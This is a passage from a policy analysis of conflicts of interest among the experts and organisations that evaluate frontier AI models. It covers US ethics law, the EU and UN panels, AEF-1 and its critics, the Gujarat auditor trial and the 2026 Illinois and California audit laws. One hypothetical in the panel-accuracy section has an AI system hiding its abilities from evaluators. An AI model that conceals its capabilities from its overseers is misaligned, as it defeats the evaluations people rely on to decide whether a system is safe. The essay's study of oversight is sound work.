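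Section 207 of the same title governs what officials do after they leave government. It permanently bars a former official from representing anyone before the government, with intent to influence it, on a matter involving specific parties in which she took part personally and substantially. The bar lasts two years for such matters that were only under her official responsibility during her last year in government. Some senior officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of others for a year, and a few very senior ones have a two-year limit. These temporary restrictions are called *cooling-off periods*.

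Under these restrictions, a panel member could still vote that a lab's model was below the threshold and join the lab the following week, provided she had not discussed the job before the vote. She could also advise her new colleagues on how the panel thinks, as long as somebody else spoke to the government. The restrictions make her contacts less valuable to the lab, but they do little to deter a lab that only wants to reward her, or an expert who hopes for such a reward.

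### The waivers for David Sacks

The best-known recent conflict-of-interest waivers in AI policy are those granted to the venture capitalist David Sacks. Trump appointed him White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and he served as a special government employee while keeping his position at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. The White House counsel's office granted him a waiver for digital assets in March 2025 and another for AI a few months later. According to the first waiver, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of investments related to digital assets, at least $85 million of it attributable to him. The legal question was whether the interests he kept were too substantial, because he was not being cleared for a seat on an advisory committee.

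In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's disclosures, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI, which his policies could help. It also reported that his waivers didn't give the value of what he still owned. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats had already asked whether he had worked more than the 130 days allowed for a special government employee. Sacks rejected the Times's account. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for such employees, that ethics officials had decided which investments he had to sell, and that his government work had cost him money.

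Both sides can be largely right about the facts. A waiver makes it legal to take part despite a conflict, so Sacks could have followed the rules while keeping investments that influenced his advice. The count of 449 companies is a poor measure of the conflict, since many of the stakes may have been tiny or only loosely related to AI. The missing values of the stakes matter more, because without them an outsider can't check the judgment that the remaining interests were too small to matter. The officials who made that judgment worked for the president who had chosen Sacks.

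Sacks gave up the post in March 2026 and continued as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. By September, he had publicly criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. His own holdings give him a possible interest in who evaluates AI companies, though they don't make his criticism wrong.

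### The European and United Nations panels

The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, must manage potential conflicts of interest. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

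The requirement covers every provider, so it applies to a European panel member even if her shares are in a competitor of the lab under review. It is also vaguer than American law, because the Act has no monetary limit for shareholdings, no exemption for index funds and no fixed waiting period after an expert leaves a lab. The AI Office can therefore deal sensibly with unforeseen cases, but a candidate can't easily predict its decision, and officials could apply the standard more strictly to people whose views they dislike.

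The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, so a member who wanted to protect a lab would have to argue that the evidence didn't justify even an investigation. A member who wanted to hurt a lab would have an easier case to make, although the Commission would still have to decide whether to act.

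These rules don't cover the evaluators companies bring in to test their models. The European Commission's AI Office held a separate workshop on how qualified and independent those evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The UN General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The rules exclude UN employees but not people who work for AI companies. That would be a serious weakness in a body that made halt findings, but this panel summarises research for governments and may not tell them what to do. The limit on affiliations stops one company from filling the panel, but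 several companies with the same interest in avoiding a halt could each have someone on it.

### The evaluators' own rules

Most of the people who examine unreleased models work for private organisations that write their own conflict rules. METR takes free tokens but no money from the labs, and its policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It also can't accept donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. Its income comes mostly from foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

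Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo's four conflict rules. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the outcome, or do work that would misrepresent its results. Apart from fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation may not take part in evaluating it.

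Apollo's recusal rule is stricter than METR's general promise to mitigate or disclose conflicts, but Apollo has more to lose if a client leaves. Suppose a lab provides $2 million of an evaluator's $5 million income and doesn't renew the contract after a critical report. The evaluator loses 40% of its income, even though no fee depended on the report's findings. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to be vulnerable to such dependence. METR avoids it by relying on donors, who may have interests of their own.

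The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The forum is the association of twelve evaluation groups whose overlapping staff Bak-Coleman had mapped, and Transluce describes itself on its *Governance* page as the forum's founder and chair. Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, as is common in young professions. They know better than most outsiders where the practical problems lie, but they also have a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify their colleagues.

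AEF-1 combines general conditions with a checklist. Two of the conditions are that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist covers specific ties, such as whether staff on the evaluation also work for the company or a direct competitor. SecureBio follows AEF-1 and adds practices such as keeping a private set of test tasks. Its principles give developers no authority to redact results to hide performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio's arrangement with Anthropic will test that principle, because Anthropic must approve publication and could withhold a whole report instead of redacting it.

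The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 18, 2026. Its more than 100 initial signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under its conditions, frontier labs should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Labs should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and be protected from retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The signatories cite AEF-1 as one example of such conditions and point to its early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The letter's demands do not bind the labs or the forum's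 members.

Disclosure is the easiest of these conditions to meet, but it can fail even when everyone is honest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the money in jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt the warning made exaggeration fair. The people they advised did not discount the suggestions enough, so their estimates rose from about $17 to about $18. A student guessing at coins has much less to lose than a professional evaluator with a reputation, so the effect may be weaker in AI. But readers of an AI report have the same difficulty knowing how much to discount it.

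### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) called the standard full of loopholes and contrasted its 19 pages with the roughly one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. He also complained that its 39 references were nearly all about AI and ignored the older literature on conflicts of interest. His comparisons with the wording of the standard are much more useful than the page and reference counts, which are weak evidence of anything.

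**Recent employment.** The checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the company last week can answer no. But the journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI around September 2025 and joined METR. He worked on METR's report on the risks at four companies, including OpenAI, in February and March 2026, but his former job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. If he had been judging OpenAI for the US government, the one-year impartiality rule would probably have required him to ask permission.

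Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to its safety report on the model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote an evaluation by Transluce that covered GPT-4o. The problem here may be less loyalty to a former client than reviewing a product he had already helped to assess. The two examples are not evidence of biased findings, but they do show that Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist and that a question about recent work would be easy to add.

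**Pending job offers.** METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered no to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, and no other question covered the talks. METR still reported them in its disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts seems to require this, so his criticism applies more to the checklist than to the standard as a whole.

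Disclosure did not remove the conflict, though. Under section 208, a government employee in job talks with Anthropic would have had to leave the assessment or get a waiver. METR criticised Anthropic in a review published alongside the assessment, which is some evidence that the evaluator's job talks did not soften its work. But outsiders can't tell what the evaluator contributed or how the report would have read if the evaluator had not taken part.

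AEF-1's condition on control covers only the company under evaluation. So, as Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching the condition, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake that OpenAI held. He gives the real example of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

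The forum's September letter largely closes this gap, since its condition covers ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general. It doesn't specify how large a minority stake must be to count as ownership. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a more precise policy on rivals. Under their rules, an expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

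AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, which none of AEF-1's specific questions would reveal. Section 208 wouldn't count a sister's shares either, so the two sets of rules are fairly close on equity. The American impartiality rule covers some ties other than shares, such as a spouse's job or board seat. An investigator whose husband sits on a lab's board may have a serious conflict even if neither of them owns shares, and an evaluation organisation that asked only about equity could miss it.

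**Future access.** Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of another invitation, but no disclosure form could, because almost every evaluator wants to return and they would all give the same answer. The September letter does more by demanding protection from retaliation and several evaluators at each lab. Even so, a lab could decline to renew an agreement and give an ordinary reason, such as a change of research priorities. Apollo's first assessment inside OpenAI already raises this problem. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it involves six people for four months, after which OpenAI can presumably choose whether to continue.

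**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators can follow AEF-1 without disclosing what their donors own. In September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund METR through charities. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Forbes estimated that the donated stake could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. His reply addresses the charge of personal profit, but the foundation still has a stake in Anthropic's success.

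Readers can trace better-documented links from METR's published list of supporters, which includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also took part. The list names the donors but not their holdings, so readers have to find these investments elsewhere and still won't know what either man owns today. Bak-Coleman is right that this information is missing. How much it matters depends on how large the stakes are and how much of METR's budget comes from the people who hold them.

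### Four candidates

Suppose an expert panel has to decide whether a lab's newest model has crossed a threshold, and four people are willing to help. The first left the lab eight months ago and still owns $3 million of its unlisted shares. The second is a professor whose research group the lab gives $200,000 of computing credits a year. The third has $400,000 in an index fund tracking the whole US stock market. The fourth is an evaluator with a job offer from the lab. In 2025, Tech Policy Press raised concerns about assessors who still hold lab shares and those who later work for companies they have assessed.

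In the table, the American panel is a federal advisory committee whose members are special government employees. The European entries are predictions, because the AI Office would have to apply a general standard to each person.

| Candidate | US federal panel | EU scientific panel | Evaluator following AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee with unsold shares | Must sell, recuse or get a waiver; also needs permission because the job ended less than a year ago | Very unlikely to count as independent | Can take part if the evaluator discloses the shares; no specific question about the old job |
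| Professor with lab credits | Probably needs permission; must also recuse or get a waiver if a halt would predictably cost the university money | Must declare the credits; could go either way | Can take part; general duty to disclose |
| Index-fund holder | Can take part | Can probably take part | Can take part |
| Evaluator with a job offer | Must turn it down, recuse or get a waiver | Very unlikely to count as independent while the offer is open | Can take part; general duty to disclose, but no specific question about the offer |

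The professor is the hardest case because the credits may pay for the research that made her an expert, yet be worth nothing to her outside it. If the lab can cancel them at will, they could influence her as much as a fee of the same size. If the lab has committed to them for three years whatever she says, she has little reason to be lenient now, though she may still hope for a renewal. The American impartiality rule at least requires someone other than the professor to consider these facts. Under AEF-1, the evaluator decides what to disclose, and readers have to infer what was left out.

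The index-fund exemption makes sense for a finding about a single lab, but less sense for an industry-wide halt. Suppose companies that depend heavily on AI make up a quarter of the fund, and a halt to all frontier development cuts their value by 40%. The third candidate would lose $40,000. An expert with $16,000 of shares in one listed lab could lose at most $16,000, yet she would need a waiver to judge that lab's model, while the fund holder could vote freely. Removing the exemption would hardly help, because many people save for retirement in such funds and the panel would lose a large share of its candidates.

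## Ways to reduce bias without losing expertise

Excluding a conflicted expert from a panel removes both her bias and her knowledge. Whether the panel becomes more accurate depends on how much the conflict distorts her vote and on who, if anyone, replaces her.

### What exclusion does to a panel's accuracy

Suppose nine experts vote on a system that really has crossed a threshold. Each recognises the crossing with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and five votes decide. If each of *n* members votes correctly with probability *p*, the probability that exactly *k* of them do is

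C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. For five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes, this gives 0.066 + 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.980, so the panel catches the crossing 98% of the time.

Now suppose four of the nine members have ties to the lab that lower their probability of being right to 0.5. All five of the other members are right with probability 0.328, and they form a majority by themselves. Exactly four of them are right with probability 0.410, and then at least one conflicted member must also be right, which has probability 0.938. Multiplying the two probabilities in each case and adding the results, down to the case where only one of the five is right, gives a probability of 0.87 that the majority is right.

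The table compares this panel with one that leaves the four seats empty and one that fills them with less expert people who recognise a crossing with probability 0.6. The false-alarm figures are based on the assumptions that members without conflicts err equally often in both directions and that a conflicted member votes for an unjustified halt only 5% of the time.

| Panel | Catches a real crossing | Raises a false alarm |
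|---|---|---|
| Nine experts without conflicts | 98% | 2% |
| Five without conflicts, four conflicted | 87% | 0.2% |
| The five alone | 94% | 6% |
| The five and four less expert replacements | 92% | 8% |

The replacements make the panel worse than leaving the seats empty would, because a weak vote counts as much as a strong one. They help only if each recognises a crossing with a probability above about 0.66. The same figure applies to the conflicted members. If their ties lowered their probability only to 0.7, keeping them would give 96%, which is better than excluding them. The average lean in the FDA voting studies was closer to this mild case than to a fall from 0.8 to 0.5, although a former lab employee with millions in shares might lean much further.

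Excluding the four also raises false alarms from 0.2% to 6%, because they had opposed nearly every halt. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, excluding them does less harm than keeping them only if more than about 8% of the systems the panel reviews have crossed.

All these figures assume that members make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they trained together and use the same tests. Suppose in one in ten real crossings, the system hides its abilities in a way that the whole community's methods miss, so all nine members vote wrongly. Even if each member is still right 80% of the time overall, the panel catches just under 90% of crossings instead of 98%. Adding more people from the same community could never raise that rate above 90%.

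### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make paid inspectors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

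1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant in the first year.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

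Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, often just below it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old system caused most of the dishonesty.

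The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

Under the old system, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules did not prevent widespread misreporting while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

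Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the bonuses for accuracy helped on their own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The trial lasted only two years, which gave plants little time to find new ways of influencing the auditors.

### Which parts could work for AI

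Assigning evaluators to labs at random can reduce bias even when few organisations are qualified. The Gujarat trial of randomly assigned auditors had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas perhaps three organisations could test whether a particular lab has automated its own research. If one of the three is lenient, a lab that chooses its evaluator can pick that one every time, but a random draw selects it a third of the time. Random assignment is impossible if only one organisation has the necessary skill. It also needs a law requiring labs to admit the evaluator drawn, because labs now decide whom to invite.

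Central payment works with any number of evaluators. It would change more for Apollo, which charges the labs it tests, than for METR, which takes no fees but still depends on the labs for access.

Re-checks are harder to organise for AI evaluations than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could return to the same pipe with the same instrument. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tests if the lab kept the same version of the model available. This would catch invented or careless scores, but it wouldn't settle what the scores meant. The rerun would also take time that evaluators rarely get. According to NPR, SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before its public release, although the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, says independent evaluations often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that labs have all the bargaining power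 and that only a legal mandate would change this.

Of the ways to reduce bias, bonuses for accuracy suit AI least. An independent laboratory can measure the true level of pollution, but two AI teams may misread a result in the same way, and paying them a bonus for agreeing would encourage this. A government could limit the bonus to checkable facts, such as whether another team can reproduce a score.

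Gujarat's auditors may also have had more room to improve than AI evaluators do. Many of them knowingly filed false readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. The experiment is strong evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can reduce deliberate misreporting, but much weaker evidence that it would correct an evaluator who honestly gives a lab too much benefit of the doubt.

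### Pooling the labs' money

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a central AI Assessment Fund. On spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference by a company.

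Pooling labs' payments in a shared fund does a lot to protect evaluators from a lab that objects to their findings. Suppose five labs each contribute $30 million. If one withdraws after a critical report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and the evaluator that wrote the report need not lose anything. If that lab had instead paid the evaluator directly and provided 40% of its income, the withdrawal would have put the evaluator in serious financial trouble.

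Pooling the labs' contributions offers less protection if a finding threatens every lab at once, because all of them would then have a reason to cut their contributions or press for a friendlier board. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading labs, should provide the initial funding, which would give the industry influence from the start. A compulsory levy would stop labs from withdrawing their money, although they could still lobby the legislature to lower the levy.

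Some older regulators already rely on levies. Drug companies pay user fees that fund much of the FDA's review work. Von Knebel says these fees are associated with faster approvals and more withdrawals of drugs for safety reasons. That doesn't show that the fees caused bad decisions, because an agency that reviews drugs sooner may discover more of their problems after they go on sale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, but a power company can't choose its inspector or refuse to pay after an unwelcome report. For halt findings, preventing the lab from choosing the evaluator or withholding the money matters more than getting the money from outside the industry.

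### Experts who testify but do not vote

A panel could hear from experts with conflicts of interest and leave the vote to others. The International Agency for Research on Cancer does this when it judges whether a substance causes cancer. "Invited specialists" with conflicts may share what they know in the meeting, but may not take part in the evaluation or draft the text that interprets the cancer data.

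In the panel example, the five experts without conflicts caught 94% of crossings. If testimony from lab staff raised each voter's chance of catching a crossing from 0.8 to 0.85, the panel would catch 97%, almost as many as nine unconflicted experts. If the testimony misled the voters and lowered that chance to 0.75, the panel would catch 90%. So the rule helps only if the voters can tell useful information from advocacy. FDA committees often hear testimony from people with financial ties to the drug's maker. Still, the rule costs almost nothing and is probably the best way to use an expert whose knowledge the panel can't replace.

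To help panel members decide how to vote, one team would make the strongest case that the system had crossed the capability threshold, another would make the strongest case that it had not, and the panel would question both. The main danger is that teams assigned to argue one side will exaggerate. In 1976, the CIA gave hawkish outside critics the same intelligence on Soviet weapons that its own analysts had used. The critics' estimate was more alarming, and much of it turned out to be wrong.

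Debate may also fail to bring experts closer together. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk at length, but their forecasts hardly changed. At the end, the median worried participant put the probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the median sceptic put it at about 0.12%. However, they were forecasting the rest of the century, and experts judging one system's present abilities can test far more. Even if the teams still disagreed, they could identify the test result that would change each side's mind, and the panel could order that test.

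Both teams would need money and the same access to the model. A lab can easily pay for its own case, while a critic may have neither staff nor data. Von Knebel notes that Canada's energy regulator pays non-industry groups and individuals to prepare evidence and take part in its hearings. An AI panel could fund the opposing team in the same way.

### Publishing votes and dissents

The FDA publishes how each committee member voted, and has members vote simultaneously so that nobody can follow an earlier vote. An AI panel could easily copy both practices. Publishing dissents would help outsiders even more, because they can't tell from a 5 to 4 vote which test the members disagreed about.

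Publicity may make members more cautious about disagreeing. After the US Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent at those meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found signs of both greater conformity and better preparation, and judged the overall effect positive.

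The risk is larger for an AI panel, because a handful of labs would learn who had voted to halt them and could quietly decline to hire those people or give them access. The panel could publish its reasons at once and the names a few years later, but the delay would also protect a member who had voted to please a lab. Peru's telecoms and energy regulators offer another partial solution. According to von Knebel, they publish a table of the comments they receive, with reasons for accepting or dismissing each one. A panel would find it harder to ignore a worrying test if it had to explain in writing why it had dismissed it.

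### Rotation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. It has long limited how many years they may stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. For a long time, the limit was seven years. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position, and nobody has announced a limit on how long they may stay.

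Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation isn't enough, since the plants could choose another auditor who was just as lenient. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation for company auditors before the American accounting reforms of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation works better if someone other than the lab picks the replacement.

Rotating the organisations that evaluate a lab loses knowledge that is hard to replace where expertise is scarce. METR's view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic changed several times as it learned more, and a new organisation would have to learn the same things again. Rotating individuals every two or three years within the same organisation would preserve more of this knowledge, but it would not reduce the organisation's own dependence on the lab.

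Rotating inspectors also does not protect decisions that more senior officials make. In late 2001, the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could check for cracks in the reactor. The commission let the plant run until February 2002, with resident inspectors there throughout. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the shutdown had been delayed largely to limit the owner's financial loss, although the chairman disputed this.

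### Public salaries near industry levels

Congress lets the SEC and the federal banking regulators pay more than the normal government scale, which is a precedent for paying AI specialists more. Hiring 40 of them at $1 million a year each would cost a government $40 million a year in salaries, about a quarter of the $150 million that five labs would provide in the pooled-funding example. Few legislators would want to defend million-dollar salaries for officials, and even those salaries might not attract someone whose shares in a growing lab could be worth many times as much.

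Higher pay doesn't reliably make people more honest. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Well-paid officials have more to lose, but that deters them only if they might be caught. Higher pay is more clearly useful for recruiting and keeping experts than for preventing bias.

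It could also make stricter rules on later jobs affordable. Von Knebel warns that cooling-off periods deter good candidates, because a person who joins the government for two years may lose a third year of her career. A government could pay her for that third year. At $500,000 each, keeping seven departing panel members away from the labs for a year would cost $3.5 million. No study in AI shows this would work, but it addresses the reason candidates refuse.

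### Members from abroad and from other fields

A panel drawn entirely from one community needs people who would make different mistakes. Robin Bloomfield, for example, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, worked in nuclear safety before he evaluated AI for the British government. Someone with that background may know little about training a language model but a lot about how companies convince themselves that a system is safe.

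The physicist Richard Feynman was an outsider on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He was not an aerospace engineer, but he showed publicly that the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters lost their flexibility in the cold. He looked at the seals partly because another commissioner, who had learned of the problem from an astronaut, pointed him to them. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that outsiders do best when insiders are willing to talk to them.

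Outsiders can also be too few to affect a panel's decisions. The European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, which published its guidelines in 2019, had only four ethicists among its 52 members. According to von Knebel, the group removed its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens to produce what industry representatives called a "positive vision". Two outsiders on a nine-member panel would lose every vote on which the other seven agreed. They would have more influence if they could order additional tests or require written answers to their questions.

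Foreign members would often have fewer personal ties to an American lab, though the largest labs recruit worldwide. But they would have a different conflict of interest, because their own country might benefit if the American lab had to stop. Governments would also hesitate to show them details of a system with military uses, so they would be easier to include in a review of published evidence than in an inspection of an unreleased model.

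### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and one of the few that psychologists have tested experimentally. In the coin-jar experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest. The paper suggests that advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate once they have warned their listeners, and that they may also do so strategically because they expect listeners to discount their advice.

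The same three researchers tested both explanations in new experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They again found that disclosure could lead advisers to give more biased advice. Letting people compare biased advice directly with unbiased advice was a partial remedy, because it helped them discount the biased advice. For AI evaluations, this would mean publishing a second team's reading of the same tests beside the conflicted expert's.

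Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers a reputation to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second finding probably doesn't apply to AI evaluation, because clients in the experiment wanted accurate advice, whereas labs choose many of the evaluators and may prefer a favourable report.

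Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, particularly when advisers get feedback or face sanctions. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain ran the original study, so he has an interest in the debate, but the argument is plausible. If an evaluator discloses that she is friends with a lab's staff, her readers learn nothing about the direction or size of any bias in her report.

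Disclosure is more useful when it goes to someone who can act on it before the work begins. An official who learns that an evaluator is negotiating for a job at the lab can choose another evaluator rather than guess how much to discount her report. Experts who know they will have to declare ties to a lab may also avoid forming them.

### What Illinois and California now require

Three state laws from 2026 set rules for AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 places the strictest requirements on the labs. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 both became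 law on September 9. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-designated "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029.

The table compares their rules on independence, using the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

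| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lab have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Can the lab choose and pay the auditor? | Yes | Yes, at market rates | Yes |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Not mentioned, but hard to reconcile with the general duty of independence |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Auditor must manage conflicts and not depend on the lab's management | No tie that could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
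| Staff who recently worked for the lab | Auditor lists any conflicts in its report | State agency to set criteria by 2028 | Barred for 12 months if the job involved the subject of the audit |
| Job talks with the lab | Auditor lists any conflicts in its report | State agency to set criteria by 2028 | Banned during the audit |

All three laws leave labs free to choose and pay their own auditors, and none requires random assignment, central payment or re-checks. Banning pay that depends on the result prevents the crudest form of influence, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the lab. Before the experiment, factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, and nearly a third of the audits were false despite penalties for false reports. Frontier labs get much more public attention than dye factories, so AI audits could be more reliable, but the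 laws do little to ensure that.

AB 1405 has the most specific rules for individual auditors. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been an audit under this law, the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the project. Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's independence standards instead of the ones listed in AB 1405.

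The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that running a public register would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. The benefit is that members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and audit firms may not punish employees who do so.

The three laws would treat Accenture differently. Besides supplying embedded evaluators to Anthropic, the firm helps promote Anthropic's tools to companies, according to NPR. Illinois bars an auditor with a "financial interest" in the lab but does not define the term, so lawyers could argue over whether a marketing partnership counts. AB 1405 explicitly covers business relationships, and a promotional partnership looks like one that could impair an auditor's independence. Under SB 813, the answer would depend on criteria that the state agency hasn't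 yet written. The agency's advisory groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those companies may notice each other's loopholes, but they would share an interest in keeping the criteria loose.

SB 813 resembles Dean Ball's plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which would have several private certifiers compete under government supervision. Under Ball's plan, labs that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. SB 813 offers less protection, since a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. This gives labs less reason to take part, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier. Ball's plan includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards. It would need them, because competition for clients led auditors in Gujarat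 to charge less and report less truthfully.

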